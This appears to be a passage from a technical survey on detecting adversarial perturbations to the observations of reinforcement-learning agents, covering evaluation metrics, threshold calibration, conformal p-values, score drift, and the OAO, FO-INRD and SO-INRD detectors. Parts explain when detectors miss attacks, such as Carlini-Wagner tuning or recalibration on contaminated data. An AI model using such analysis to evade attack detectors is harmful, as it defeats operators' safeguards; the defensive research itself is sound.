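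Detectors with similar AUCs can have very different false-positive rates (FPRs) at the same detection rate. In the fault benchmark of Mittag and colleagues, a detector that estimates how common each state is had an AUC of 0.919 for a stuck actuator, and one that predicts the next state had an AUC of 0.927 when the simulator exaggerated each movement. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, the first had to flag 51% of clean steps and the second 17%. In membership inference, *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two methods with AUCs of about 0.81, one of which fails at low FPRs.

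The AUC is still useful early in development, before anyone has chosen a threshold, for finding out whether a score carries any information. It also uses every score in the test, so it fluctuates less than a TPR that depends on the few highest clean scores. A partial AUC, which covers only low FPRs, is a compromise. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports one alongside the TPR at low FPR because it is more stable than a single point on the curve.

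Accuracy, precision and F1 all depend on the attack rate in the test. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is high only when both are. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% gets these results:

| Attack rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.5% | 50% | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 98.9% | 99% | 47.6% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 8.3% | 0.15 |

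At the two lower attack rates, a detector that never raises an alarm is more accurate than this one. A test with equal numbers of clean and perturbed observations avoids that problem but gives both errors equal weight. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple membership inference method that was right 60% of the time in a balanced test. At an FPR of 0.1% it identified no members, and it was no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. Most of its success came from correctly identifying examples that were not in the training data.

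*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends balanced accuracy where the two errors are about equally harmful and TPR at low FPR where false alarms are much worse. Where misses are much worse, it recommends fixing a low miss rate and measuring how many negatives the method classifies correctly. It makes sense to choose the metric for agents in the same way. If an alarm only saves a few seconds of video for later review, false alarms do little harm, and a 1% cap on the false-positive rate may be needlessly strict.

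F1 is a suitable metric when the detector's threshold is already fixed and the test data has the attack rate the operator expects. It is easy to misread when half the test observations are adversarial, because a detector that flags everything then gets an F1 of 0.67.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against TPR over all thresholds. The area under it gives more weight than the AUC to performance at low FPRs, according to *Resolving power* (2023), but is hard to estimate precisely from small samples in which positives are rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) points out that the area for a detector that guesses at random equals the share of positives. An area of 0.4 is therefore below the chance level of 0.5 in a balanced test, but far above the chance level of 0.01 when one observation in 100 is perturbed.

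Many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve to the AUC when positives are rare, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that rarity alone does not justify the preference. The precision-recall curve is most useful when an analyst will review the most suspicious episodes in order and wants to know how many will be real attacks. Readers cannot directly compare areas under this curve across studies that perturb different shares of observations, but they can compare TPRs at 1% FPR if the studies' other definitions match.

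### Setting the threshold from a calibration run

The procedure itself is short:

1. Freeze the policy, the detector and the preprocessing of observations. Run the agent without an attacker, and divide the recording by whole episodes into a calibration set and a test set. A detector that learns from clean data needs a third set for training.
2. Compute the detection score for every decision unit in the calibration set.
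3. Choose the threshold that gives the desired FPR on those scores.
4. Apply the threshold, unchanged, to the test set. Count the false alarms and report the achieved FPR next to the TPR.

The data has to be split into calibration and test sets by episode, because neighbouring observations are nearly identical. If one goes into the calibration set and the next into the test set, the test set provides almost no independent check. The episodes also have to differ from one another. A deterministic policy in a deterministic emulator plays the same game every time from the same start, so a hundred such episodes contain no more information than one.

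The simplest way to choose the threshold is to take an empirical quantile. With 1,000 calibration scores sorted from lowest to highest, the tester flags anything above the 990th, which leaves ten scores above the threshold. The alternative is to flag scores more than $t$ standard deviations from the mean. The right $t$ then depends on the shape of the distribution:

| What the tester assumes about clean scores | $t$ for an FPR of 1%, counting both tails |
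|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.58 |
| Laplace (a sharper peak and heavier tails) | 3.26 |
| Only a finite variance (Chebyshev's inequality) | 10 |

Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most $1/t^2$ of any distribution lies $t$ or more standard deviations from its mean, so a threshold at $t=10$ keeps the FPR at or below 1% whatever the distribution's shape. That threshold is too high to be useful, because with the normal distributions of the AUC table, even the detector with an AUC of 0.99 would detect almost no adversarial observations.

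The Gaussian threshold, by contrast, is too low if the scores actually follow a Laplace distribution. At $t=2.58$, the FPR is then 2.6% instead of 1%. The relative error grows further out in the tail, where $t=3.29$ gives an FPR of 0.1% for Gaussian scores but nearly 1% for Laplace scores.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen express their threshold in standard deviations but avoid this problem because they choose $t$ to give the desired FPR on the clean run, which amounts to taking an empirical quantile of the distance from the mean. Anyone reproducing their method should choose $t$ the same way rather than fix it at 2.58.

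A stricter empirical rule sets the threshold at the highest clean score in a validation set. A single unusual clean step can determine this threshold, and adding more clean data can raise it but never lower it. Mittag and colleagues use this rule for the prediction-based detector, which had the best average AUC of the eight they tested. On the exaggerated movements, this detector had an AUC of 0.927 but took on average 297 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm. A detector based on statistics of recent steps took 27, with an AUC of 0.899 and a threshold at a high percentile of clean scores.

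Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's test is also two-sided, so it flags scores far below the clean mean as well as far above it. They found that scores were consistently higher under attack, which suggests flagging only high ones. For Gaussian scores, a one-sided threshold at 1% FPR is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.58. At an AUC of 0.95, this raises the TPR from 40% to 50%. The gain would be larger if the clean distribution had a long lower tail, because most of the two-sided test's false positives would then come from unusually low scores.

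The argument for keeping both sides is that an attacker who knows the detector may try to lower the score and overshoot. A compromise is to give the lower tail a small share of the false alarms, say 0.1% out of the 1%.

### How far the achieved rate can be from 1%

Suppose the tester fixes a threshold, tries it on 1,000 new, independent clean samples, and counts ten false alarms. The estimated FPR is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. For the Atari agent, that range corresponds to roughly 270 to 970 false alarms an hour.

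Choosing the threshold from a finite sample adds a similar error. In a simulation with Gaussian scores, Tong and colleagues drew 1,000 datasets and each time picked the lowest threshold that kept the FPR in the dataset at or below 5%. The true FPR exceeded 5% about half the time. Five-fold cross-validation did no better.

Their remedy is to aim lower on purpose. If the tester uses one of $n$ independent clean scores as the threshold and leaves $m$ of them above it, the probability that the true FPR exceeds $\alpha$ is at most

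$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^{i}(1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

The tester chooses the largest $m$ for which this sum is no more than a tolerance $\delta$. The rule is still in use: Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adopt it in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*. Even the highest clean score is too low a threshold unless

$$n\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

so 95% confidence of staying below an FPR of 1% takes at least 299 clean scores. With 1,000 scores, the rule leaves four above the threshold instead of ten, and the expected FPR is about 0.5%. With the bell curves and an AUC of 0.95, this lowers the TPR from 50% to 40%. With 10,000 scores the expected FPR is about 0.84% and the TPR about 47%, so a longer calibration run buys back most of the loss.

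All these figures assume independent samples, which Tong and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. Consecutive observations of an agent are far from independent. If false flags come in runs averaging ten steps, as in the earlier example, it takes about 19,000 consecutive steps to estimate the FPR as precisely as 1,000 independent samples would. That is only about 21 minutes of Atari play. But a tester who treats 1,000 consecutive steps as 1,000 independent samples will overestimate the precision of the result, because those steps are worth only about 50.

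Pintor and colleagues avoided correlation between steps by taking one random step from each episode. They used 500 clean samples to train their detectors and another 1,000 to test them. This discards most of the data, but it allows the ordinary formulas to be used. Mittag and colleagues kept every step and used a bootstrap over episodes. They drew whole episodes at random with replacement, recomputed the metric each time, and used the spread of the results to get confidence intervals. The bootstrap accounts for the correlation within episodes, but it can't make up for a small number of episodes, and their benchmark has 20 per type of fault.

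### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration turns any detection score into a p-value, a number that is small when an observation looks unusual compared with clean ones. For an observation with score $s$ and $n$ calibration scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, where high scores are suspicious, it is

$$u(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

The detector flags an observation $s$ if its p-value $u(s)\le0.01$. The probability of flagging a new clean observation is at most 1%, regardless of the score distribution or the detector's quality. With fewer than 99 calibration scores, the p-value is always above 0.01, so the detector never flags anything.

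The rule is almost the same as the empirical quantile, and its guarantee is weaker than it first appears. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that the 1% is an average over all the calibration sets a tester might have collected. A tester has only one. For continuous scores, the FPR that this one set produces follows a Beta distribution,

$$\mathrm{FPR}\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\;n+1-\ell),\qquad \ell=\lfloor(n+1)\alpha\rfloor.$$

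With 1,000 calibration scores, 95% of testers would have a true FPR between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Even with 1,600 scores, about one tester in thirty would have a true FPR above 1.5%. Bates and colleagues therefore adjust the p-values so that, with a confidence the tester chooses, they are valid for the tester's own calibration set and for all thresholds at once. With 1,000 scores and 90% confidence, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

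An unlucky calibration set also affects every later decision in the same direction, because all the p-values come from the same $n$ scores. This dependence matters for a detector that combines the p-values from a window of steps, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats it as the main difficulty in testing many observations together. Bates and colleagues studied Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values that assumes they are independent. With three test observations for every calibration score and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate approaches 20.5% on average in large samples, and it exceeds 71% for one calibration set in ten.

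Someone reviewing a recording afterwards can control the share of flags that are false, which is closer to what they care about than the FPR. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the expected share below a set level by sorting a batch of p-values and choosing how many to flag. Bates and colleagues proved that it works with conformal p-values, even though these depend on one another. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) adds upper limits on the share that hold simultaneously, so the reviewer can look at the results before deciding how many flags to follow up. Both methods need the whole batch, so they do not help a detector that must judge each observation as it arrives.

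None of these methods guarantees any particular TPR. Random scores calibrated conformally to a 1% false-positive rate would meet that target but catch only 1% of attacks. The guarantees also require new clean observations to be exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Bates and colleagues assume full independence for their stronger results. A sequence of game frames meets neither condition. Calibrating on one random step per episode, or on one score per episode, comes closer if later episodes resemble earlier ones.

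### When clean observations change

After deployment, the detector's scores on clean observations often stop resembling the scores used for calibration. A camera ages, a game reaches a level missing from the calibration data, or an engineer retrains the policy and shifts every score computed from its network. For Gaussian scores with a one-sided threshold set at 1% FPR, a rise of half a standard deviation in the clean mean increases the FPR to 3.4%, or about 1,800 false alarms an hour at 15 observations per second. A rise of one standard deviation increases the FPR to 9.2%.

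Detector scores can drift within a single episode. In fault-free runs of a simulated moon lander, five of the eight detectors tested by Mittag and colleagues gave late steps higher scores than early ones, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.68. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread, an AUC of 0.66 would mean a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations, so a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on early steps would flag about 4% of late ones. Calibrating on complete episodes corrects the average false-positive rate, but false alarms are still concentrated towards the end. A separate threshold for each phase of the episode would spread them more evenly, but there would be less data to calibrate each one.

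Regularly recalculating the threshold from recent observations, to keep up with slower changes, is risky if some of those observations may be perturbed. Suppose an attacker perturbs 2% of the observations, and all of these score higher than any clean one. If the operator resets the threshold to flag the top 1% of recent scores, the detector will miss half of the perturbed observations from then on, and the falling number of alarms will look like an improvement. The operator therefore needs to recalibrate on new runs known to be free of attacks after every change to the policy, the sensors or the environment. Between those runs, the operator can watch the overall alarm rate, but a rise from 1% to 3% could mean either that the clean observations have changed or that an attack has begun.

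## Detectors that probe the policy around an observation

A tester can build a detector from the trained policy alone. The detector changes the observation slightly, runs the policy again, and turns the change in the policy's output into a detection score. It needs no model of the game and, in principle, no examples of attacks, because clean observations are enough to set the threshold. This approach assumes that the policy responds differently to small changes to an adversarial observation than to a clean one.

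Early evidence for this came from image classifiers. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured how the boundary between two classes curves near an image. On average, it curved one way near ordinary images and the other way near images altered by DeepFool. On a small network, the sign of the curvature alone correctly identified 97% of original images and 96% of perturbed ones. Accuracy fell when they multiplied the perturbations by two or five, which they attributed to the method's reliance on local geometry. More recently, *GradID* (2025) used a similar idea to detect adversarial images from how sharply the classifier's loss changes around them.

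### OAO: how noise shifts the odds between actions

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed the detector that later work on agents calls OAO. They designed it for image classifiers, but it can be applied to a policy by treating actions as classes.

Write $z_a(s)$ for the network's raw output for action $a$, known as its logit. After a softmax, the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two actions. Let $\hat a$ be the action that the policy prefers on the observation it received. For any other action $b$ and a random noise vector $\eta$, the detector measures how far the noise shifts the log-odds towards $b$:

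$$g_b(s,\eta)=\big[z_b(s+\eta)-z_{\hat a}(s+\eta)\big]-\big[z_b(s)-z_{\hat a}(s)\big]$$

Some pairs of actions are easier to confuse than others, so the detector subtracts the mean shift for that pair on clean data, $\mu_{\hat a,b}$, and divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma_{\hat a,b}$. It averages the result over many noise vectors to get $\bar g_b(s)$, and flags the observation if

$$\max_{b\neq\hat a}\big\{\bar g_b(s)-\tau_{\hat a,b}\big\}\ge 0,$$

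where $\tau_{\hat a,b}$ is a threshold for that pair.

Suppose an attack has switched a Pong agent's choice from "down" to "up", and "up" now leads "down" by 1.0 in logits. Adding noise to the observation reduces the average lead to 0.4, a shift of 0.6 towards "down". On clean observations where the policy picks "up", noise shifts the lead towards "down" by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standardized shift is $(0.6-0.1)/0.15\approx3.3$, which is suspicious even though the policy still picks "up" on the noisy copies.

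Roth and colleagues suggest that an attack fits its perturbation closely to one input, and noise spoils the fit. In their tests, a perturbed image was typically less than a tenth as far from its original as from any other image in the dataset, so random changes tended to favour the original class over wrong classes other than the attack's. Perturbed images were also slightly further from the nearest class boundary than ordinary images, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, so closeness to a boundary does not explain why they stood out.

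The action with the largest excess over its threshold is also a guess at what the policy would have chosen without the attack. In image classification, a refined version of this guess was 92.7% accurate on perturbed images with the best of three networks. Such a guess could help an agent that has to act at every step. An agent that can sometimes go without acting can skip flagged observations instead, as *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes.

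Roth and colleagues describe OAO as attack-agnostic, but the published version sets its thresholds on a mixture of natural and perturbed images. They also expected better results against Carlini and Wagner's attack if they calibrated on perturbations with a Euclidean limit instead of a limit per pixel. Attack examples help because a 1% false-positive rate doesn't determine the individual thresholds. An Atari game with 18 actions has 306 ordered pairs of actions, and the tester can divide the false alarms among them in many ways. With attack examples, the tester can find the division that detects the most attacks. Without them, the tester can apply a single threshold to all the standardized shifts and set it on clean data, though this would probably detect fewer attacks. Each pair still needs its own mean and standard deviation, which are hard to estimate for an action the policy rarely chooses.

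OAO's detection rate also depends on the amount of noise. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) tested OAO against an attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss on small colour photographs with pixel values from −1 to 1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, OAO caught 38.2% of perturbed images when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 and 96.6% when the standard deviation was 0.1.

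With noise of standard deviation 10, OAO's detection rate was still 96.9%, which is strange for a test of how the network behaves near an image. Noise that strong pushes more than 90% of pixel values to the minimum or maximum, leaving almost no trace of the image. The shift OAO measures then depends almost entirely on how far the chosen class led before the noise was added. Hosseini and colleagues had set the attack's confidence parameter to 50, which favours a very large lead, so at this noise level OAO was probably detecting overconfident outputs. An attack that stops just after the preferred action changes would not produce such outputs.

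OAO also requires a lot of computation. Roth and colleagues drew 256 noisy copies for each combination of noise type and size, so an Atari agent making fifteen decisions a second would need 3,840 extra policy evaluations a second per combination. They found that using only the best combination, with fewer copies, cut the time by a factor of ten without a large drop in performance.

### FO-INRD: how noise changes the loss

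Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen introduced the first-order detector, FO-INRD, as a simple baseline for agents. They took the idea of using random noise from Roth and colleagues and from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019). Yu, Hu and colleagues proposed that tampering with an image makes further adversarial directions around it either harder to find by following gradients or much denser.

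FO-INRD replaces the table of action pairs with one number, the cross-entropy loss $J(s,\hat a)$ of the action that the policy currently prefers. The detector adds one random Gaussian vector $\eta$ and measures the change in the loss:

$$\mathcal K(s,\eta)=J(s+\eta,\hat a)-J(s,\hat a)$$

The action $\hat a$ stays the same in both terms, even if the policy prefers another action on the noisy copy. Computing the score requires two policy evaluations and no gradients. The detector flags the observation if its score is more than $t$ standard deviations from the mean score on clean observations.

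If the loss were linear over the distance the noise covers, the score would be

$$\mathcal K(s,\eta)\approx\nabla_sJ(s,\hat a)\cdot\eta.$$

For noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ in each value, this has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\epsilon\lVert\nabla_sJ\rVert_2$. The scores of clean and perturbed observations would then differ only in spread. A perturbed observation with a steep loss could score in either tail. One with a flat loss would score near the centre, and no threshold on distance from the mean could detect it.

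Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found instead that the means differed, so the linear approximation must fail at this distance. The next term of the expansion shows what the difference in means reflects. Averaged over the noise,

$$\mathbb E_\eta[\mathcal K(s,\eta)]\approx\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\nabla_s^2J(s,\hat a),$$

where $\nabla_s^2J$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input values, and its trace adds up the curvatures along all the input axes. Despite its name, the first-order detector seems to work by picking up curvature. It does so inefficiently, because the linear part contributes random variation to every score. Averaging over several noise vectors would reduce the variation but take more evaluations.

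The FO-INRD paper writes its noise as $\mathcal N(0,\epsilon I)$, which normally makes $\epsilon$ the variance of each value, but its formula for the spread of the scores uses $\epsilon$ as the standard deviation. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose between the two readings. For $\epsilon=0.0001$, the noise is a hundred times larger under the first (standard deviation 0.01) than under the second (0.0001).

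### SO-INRD: how far the loss departs from its linear prediction

The second-order detector, SO-INRD, removes the linear part by computing it and subtracting it. It also replaces the random direction with one derived from the gradient. For each observation $s$, it works as follows:

1. Run the policy on $s$, note the preferred action $\hat a$ and compute $J(s,\hat a)$.
2. Compute the gradient $g=\nabla_sJ(s,\hat a)$, holding $\hat a$ fixed.
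3. Form the step $\displaystyle \eta=\epsilon\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(g)}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$.
4. Run the policy on $s+\eta$ and compute the score $\mathcal L(s)=J(s+\eta,\hat a)-\big[J(s,\hat a)+g\cdot\eta\big]$.
5. Flag $s$ if $|\mathcal L(s)-\bar{\mathcal L}|>t\,\sigma$, where $\bar{\mathcal L}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the score over the calibration run.

The expression in square brackets is the loss that a straight-line extrapolation predicts after the step. A negative score means that the loss rose by less than predicted, or fell. If a quadratic approximates the loss well over the step, then

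$$\mathcal L(s)\approx\tfrac12\,\eta^\top\nabla_s^2J(s,\hat a)\,\eta,$$

so the score measures the curvature of the loss along the step.

In an invented example with one input value, the loss at $s$ is 0.2 with a slope of 1, and $\epsilon=0.1$, so the step is 0.1 and the predicted loss is 0.3. The typical clean observation in this example has a curvature of −8, which gives an actual loss of 0.26 and a score of $\tfrac12\times(-8)\times0.1^2=-0.04$. A perturbed observation with a curvature of −1 has an actual loss of 0.295 and a score of −0.005. If clean scores have a mean of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the perturbed score is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the detector flags it at any threshold below that.

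Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen omit the factor of one half from their quadratic expansion. This doesn't affect their detector, which computes the score directly from the loss rather than from the expansion. Even if every score doubled, the clean mean and standard deviation would double too, so the perturbed observation would still be 3.5 standard deviations from the clean mean. The factor matters only when converting a score into a curvature.

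#### The direction and length of the step

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen would ideally have measured the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves downwards most strongly. But the Hessian for an Atari stack of 28,224 values has about 797 million entries, and they judged the calculation too slow to repeat for every observation. A single step along the sign of the gradient is a substitute that takes much less computation.

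There is also reason to expect that direction to be informative. An attacker who balances a target action's loss against the distance from the clean observation stops where the gradients of the two terms cancel. The loss gradient there points in a direction that reduces the distance, so stepping along it roughly reverses part of the attack, although taking the sign of each component changes the direction somewhat.

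Dividing by $\lVert g\rVert_2$ makes the step longer where the loss is flatter. The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1/\lVert g\rVert_2$, which depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the input values but not on its overall size. The score still depends on that size, because in the quadratic approximation halving the gradient doubles the step and quadruples the score.

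This can cause both false alarms and missed attacks. In the one-dimensional example, a clean observation with the usual curvature of −8 but a slope of 0.5 has a step of 0.2 and a score of −0.16. That is 12 standard deviations below the clean mean, so the detector raises a false alarm. A perturbed observation with a curvature of −1 and a slope of 0.35 scores about −0.04, the same as a typical clean one, so the detector misses it. A real calibration run contains observations with many slopes, so the clean standard deviation already accounts for some of this variation, but the wider clean distribution also makes attacks harder to detect. Rescoring the same observations with a fixed step length would show how much of a detector's success comes from curvature and how much from the size of the gradient.

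For a DQN agent, the tester must also decide how to turn Q-values into probabilities. Huang and colleagues used a softmax with a temperature of 1 for their attacks, which leaves the Q-values unscaled. The resulting probabilities can be nearly equal. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the game Seaquest, the average gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions was about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 0.04 makes the best action only 4% more probable than the second. At a temperature of 0.1, it would be about 49% more probable, and the gradient, the step and the score would all change. Testers who use different temperatures are therefore running different detectors, even with the same policy and $\epsilon$.

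SO-INRD requires one gradient and two policy evaluations per observation. The agent already needs one of those evaluations to choose its action, so the detector adds one gradient and one evaluation. This is far less computation than OAO needs for its hundreds of noisy copies, which makes SO-INRD practical for an agent that acts many times a second.

### Why an attack might limit negative curvature

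The argument for SO-INRD starts with an attacker who wants the policy to choose a target action and searches for a nearby observation where the loss for that action is low. If the loss curves strongly downwards in some direction, moving a little further that way would reduce it faster and faster. An attacker who minimizes the loss would keep going, so the search should end at an observation where the loss has no strong negative curvature.

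Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen make this precise as their Proposition 3.4. They model the attacker as minimizing

$$f(s)=J(s,\tau)+D(s),$$

where $\tau$ is the target action (or, more generally, a target distribution over actions) and $D$ is a convex function that measures the distance from the clean observation. In the notation used here, the proposition is:

**Proposition 3.4.** Suppose no eigenvalue of the Hessian of $D$ exceeds $\beta>0$. If $s^*$ is a local minimum of $f$, then the smallest eigenvalue of $\nabla_s^2J(s^*,\tau)$ is at least $-\beta$.

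*Proof.* At a local minimum of a twice-differentiable function, the curvature cannot be negative in any direction. Let $v$ be an eigenvector of $\nabla_s^2J(s^*,\tau)$ of length 1 that belongs to its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$. Then

$$0\le v^\top\nabla_s^2f(s^*)\,v=v^\top\nabla_s^2J(s^*,\tau)\,v+v^\top\nabla_s^2D(s^*)\,v\le\lambda_{\min}+\beta,$$

and so $\lambda_{\min}\ge-\beta$. ∎

$\beta$ reflects how sharply the attacker's distance penalty grows. The penalty can keep the attacker at a point where the loss has negative curvature, but only if the penalty's positive curvature is large enough to offset it. If $D(s)=\tfrac12\lVert s-s_0\rVert_2^2$, where $s_0$ is the clean observation, then $\beta=1$, so the curvature of −1 in the example is just within the limit and the clean value of −8 is outside it.

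In Carlini and Wagner's attack, $\beta$ depends on a constant $c$ that the attacker chooses. Their objective adds the squared distance to $c$ times the loss, and dividing it by $c$ gives $J+\tfrac1c\lVert s-s_0\rVert_2^2$, so $\beta=2/c$. With $c=2$ the curvature can be no lower than −1, but with $c=0.25$ the limit is −8, which would not separate the two observations in the example. An attacker who searches for the smallest $c$ that still changes the action gets a smaller perturbation and also a weaker limit on curvature. This may be one reason SO-INRD finds Carlini and Wagner's perturbations harder to detect than those of FGSM. The calculation is only suggestive, because their attack uses a modified loss and SO-INRD uses the cross-entropy.

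### What the argument leaves unexplained

#### Clean observations

The proposition puts a lower limit on the curvature at adversarial observations, but a detector needs the curvature at clean observations to be different. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen explain that training adjusts the network's weights to do well over all the states the agent visits. No optimization procedure has adjusted the clean observations, so the same limit does not apply to them. Their curvature still need not be strongly negative. If the loss around clean observations had been almost flat, SO-INRD would have failed even though the proposition held.

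The more negative scores of clean observations are therefore an empirical finding. In the Atari games that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested, clean scores were generally negative and close together, and all six attack methods produced clearly higher ones. Fawzi and colleagues' results on images are a partial precedent because they concern the curvature of the boundary between classes, not the curvature of the loss. Anyone applying SO-INRD to a new kind of policy or task should plot the clean scores before relying on it.

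#### Networks made of straight pieces

There is a more basic problem with reading the score as a second derivative. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With such a network, the logits are linear functions of the input within each of a huge number of small regions. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss in this case:

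$$\nabla_s^2J=W\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W^\top,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the logits and $p$ is the vector of action probabilities. They proved that this matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Wherever the Hessian exists, the loss cannot have negative curvature in any direction, whether the observation is clean or perturbed.

The rank of this matrix is also at most the number of actions, which is far below the number of pixels, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero. The quantity Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen wanted to measure would then be the same for every observation, and the limit in Proposition 3.4 would hold trivially for both clean and perturbed observations. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen trained their agents with a method they attribute to Wang and colleagues, whose network has ReLUs between all adjacent layers. If they used that network too, the result applies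 to their agents.

Negative scores can still occur because the detector takes a finite step, which can cross from one linear region to another. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) similarly notes that the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues almost everywhere, even though the function as a whole isn't convex. Suppose the loss rises with a slope of 1 for the first 0.05 of the step and 0.2 for the remaining 0.05. The loss rises by 0.06, but the initial slope predicts a rise of 0.1, so the score is −0.04. This matches the clean score from the earlier example, although the second derivative is now zero on both sides of the bend.

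So for a ReLU network, SO-INRD probably measures how the slope of the loss changes between regions. If $\epsilon$ is so small that the step stays inside one region, every score is zero or positive and the separation that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen observed disappears. Replacing the finite difference with an exact second derivative along the same direction, which takes about as much computation as a gradient, would also remove all negative scores.

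The attacker's incentive still gives a useful result if the proof uses finite steps as well. Suppose that the loss is differentiable at $s^*$ and that the attacker's objective is no lower at $s^*+\eta$ than at $s^*$. The gradients of $J$ and $D$ cancel at $s^*$, and rearranging $f(s^*+\eta)\ge f(s^*)$ gives

$$J(s^*+\eta,\tau)-J(s^*,\tau)-\nabla_sJ(s^*,\tau)\cdot\eta\ \ge\ -\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\eta\rVert_2^2.$$

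The left-hand side is the SO-INRD score for action $\tau$. With $\beta=1$ and a step of 0.1, it must be at least −0.005, so the bent loss above, which scores −0.04, could not occur at the attacker's solution. This version does not need a Hessian, but the attacker's solution must do at least as well as the point the detector's step reaches, so a minimum over a much smaller neighbourhood isn't enough. In an Atari stack, a step of 0.001 in every value has a Euclidean length of about 0.17 and may cross many linear regions.

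#### Attacks that do not end at a minimum

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks often don't reach a local minimum of $f$, and they use the proposition to make qualitative predictions. They argue that attacks with a fixed budget still implicitly solve a similar problem, because limiting the distance has much the same effect as penalizing it.

The analogy fails at the edge of the budget. Suppose the loss of the target action is $1-s-4s^2$ and the attacker can raise $s$ from 0 to at most 0.1. The loss falls over this whole range, so the attacker's best choice is $s=0.1$, where the curvature is −8. The attacker stops there because the budget has run out, which can happen at any curvature.

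FGSM moves every value with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its budget, and its iterative variants leave many values there. Proposition 3.4 therefore explains little of SO-INRD's success against these methods, which is where the detector does best. A large perturbation may raise the detector's scores by taking the observation into a part of the input space unlike anything in the policy's training, where the loss may have a different shape. The size of the gradient may also matter, since it affects the length of the detector's step.

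#### Failed attacks and untargeted attacks

The proposition concerns the loss for the attacker's target action $\tau$. Because $\tau$ is unavailable to the detector, it uses $\hat a$, the action the policy prefers on the received observation. The two actions are the same if the attack made the policy prefer $\tau$. Otherwise, the detector measures the curvature of a loss that the attacker was not minimizing.

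Suppose an attacker tries to make a Pong agent choose "up", but the agent still chooses "down". The limit on curvature applies to the loss for "up", but SO-INRD computes its score for "down", so the theory doesn't predict a high score. This is another reason to report separate true-positive rates for all perturbed observations and for those that change the action.

An untargeted attack fits the argument even less well, because the attacker tries to raise the loss of the original action $a^*$ without choosing a replacement. At a local maximum of $J(s,a^*)-D(s)$, the same reasoning shows that the largest eigenvalue of $\nabla_s^2J(s,a^*)$ is at most $\beta$. If the attack fails to change the action, the detector scores $J(s,a^*)$, whose curvature can be arbitrarily negative under this bound. If the attack succeeds, the detector scores the loss of the policy's new preferred action, which the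 attacker reduced only indirectly.

#### The lower tail

Both the theory and the experiments suggest that attacks raise the score, but SO-INRD also flags unusually low scores. A two-sided test would make sense for FO-INRD if the linear approximation held, because a steeper loss would then spread the scores in both directions. SO-INRD subtracts the linear part, so that reason doesn't apply to it. Some of its low scores may come from clean observations with small gradients, where the step is long. If many false alarms fall in the lower tail, a tester can check this by comparing the gradient norms of those observations with the norms of other clean observations.

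#### Policies trained to be robust

SO-INRD may also work differently on a policy that has already been hardened against attacks. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) defines $\gamma$ as the largest gap between the loss and its linear prediction within a given range of an image. The SO-INRD score is the same kind of gap for one particular step, so its absolute value is at most $\gamma$ if the step stays within that range. In the paper's experiments, $\gamma$ was smaller for classifiers trained against stronger attacks, and the paper proposes a training method that penalizes a large $\gamma$.

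If hardening does the same to a policy, clean and perturbed scores will both move towards zero, and the gap between them will shrink. Detection won't necessarily get worse, because the spread of the clean scores may shrink too. In the one-dimensional example, dividing every score by ten would still leave the perturbed observation 3.5 standard deviations away. If the gap shrank tenfold but the standard deviation only halved, the observation would be 0.7 standard deviations away, and the detector would almost certainly miss it. Combining the two defences therefore requires recalibrating the detector on the hardened policy and measuring its true-positive rate again.

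## Detectors that learn what normal operation looks like

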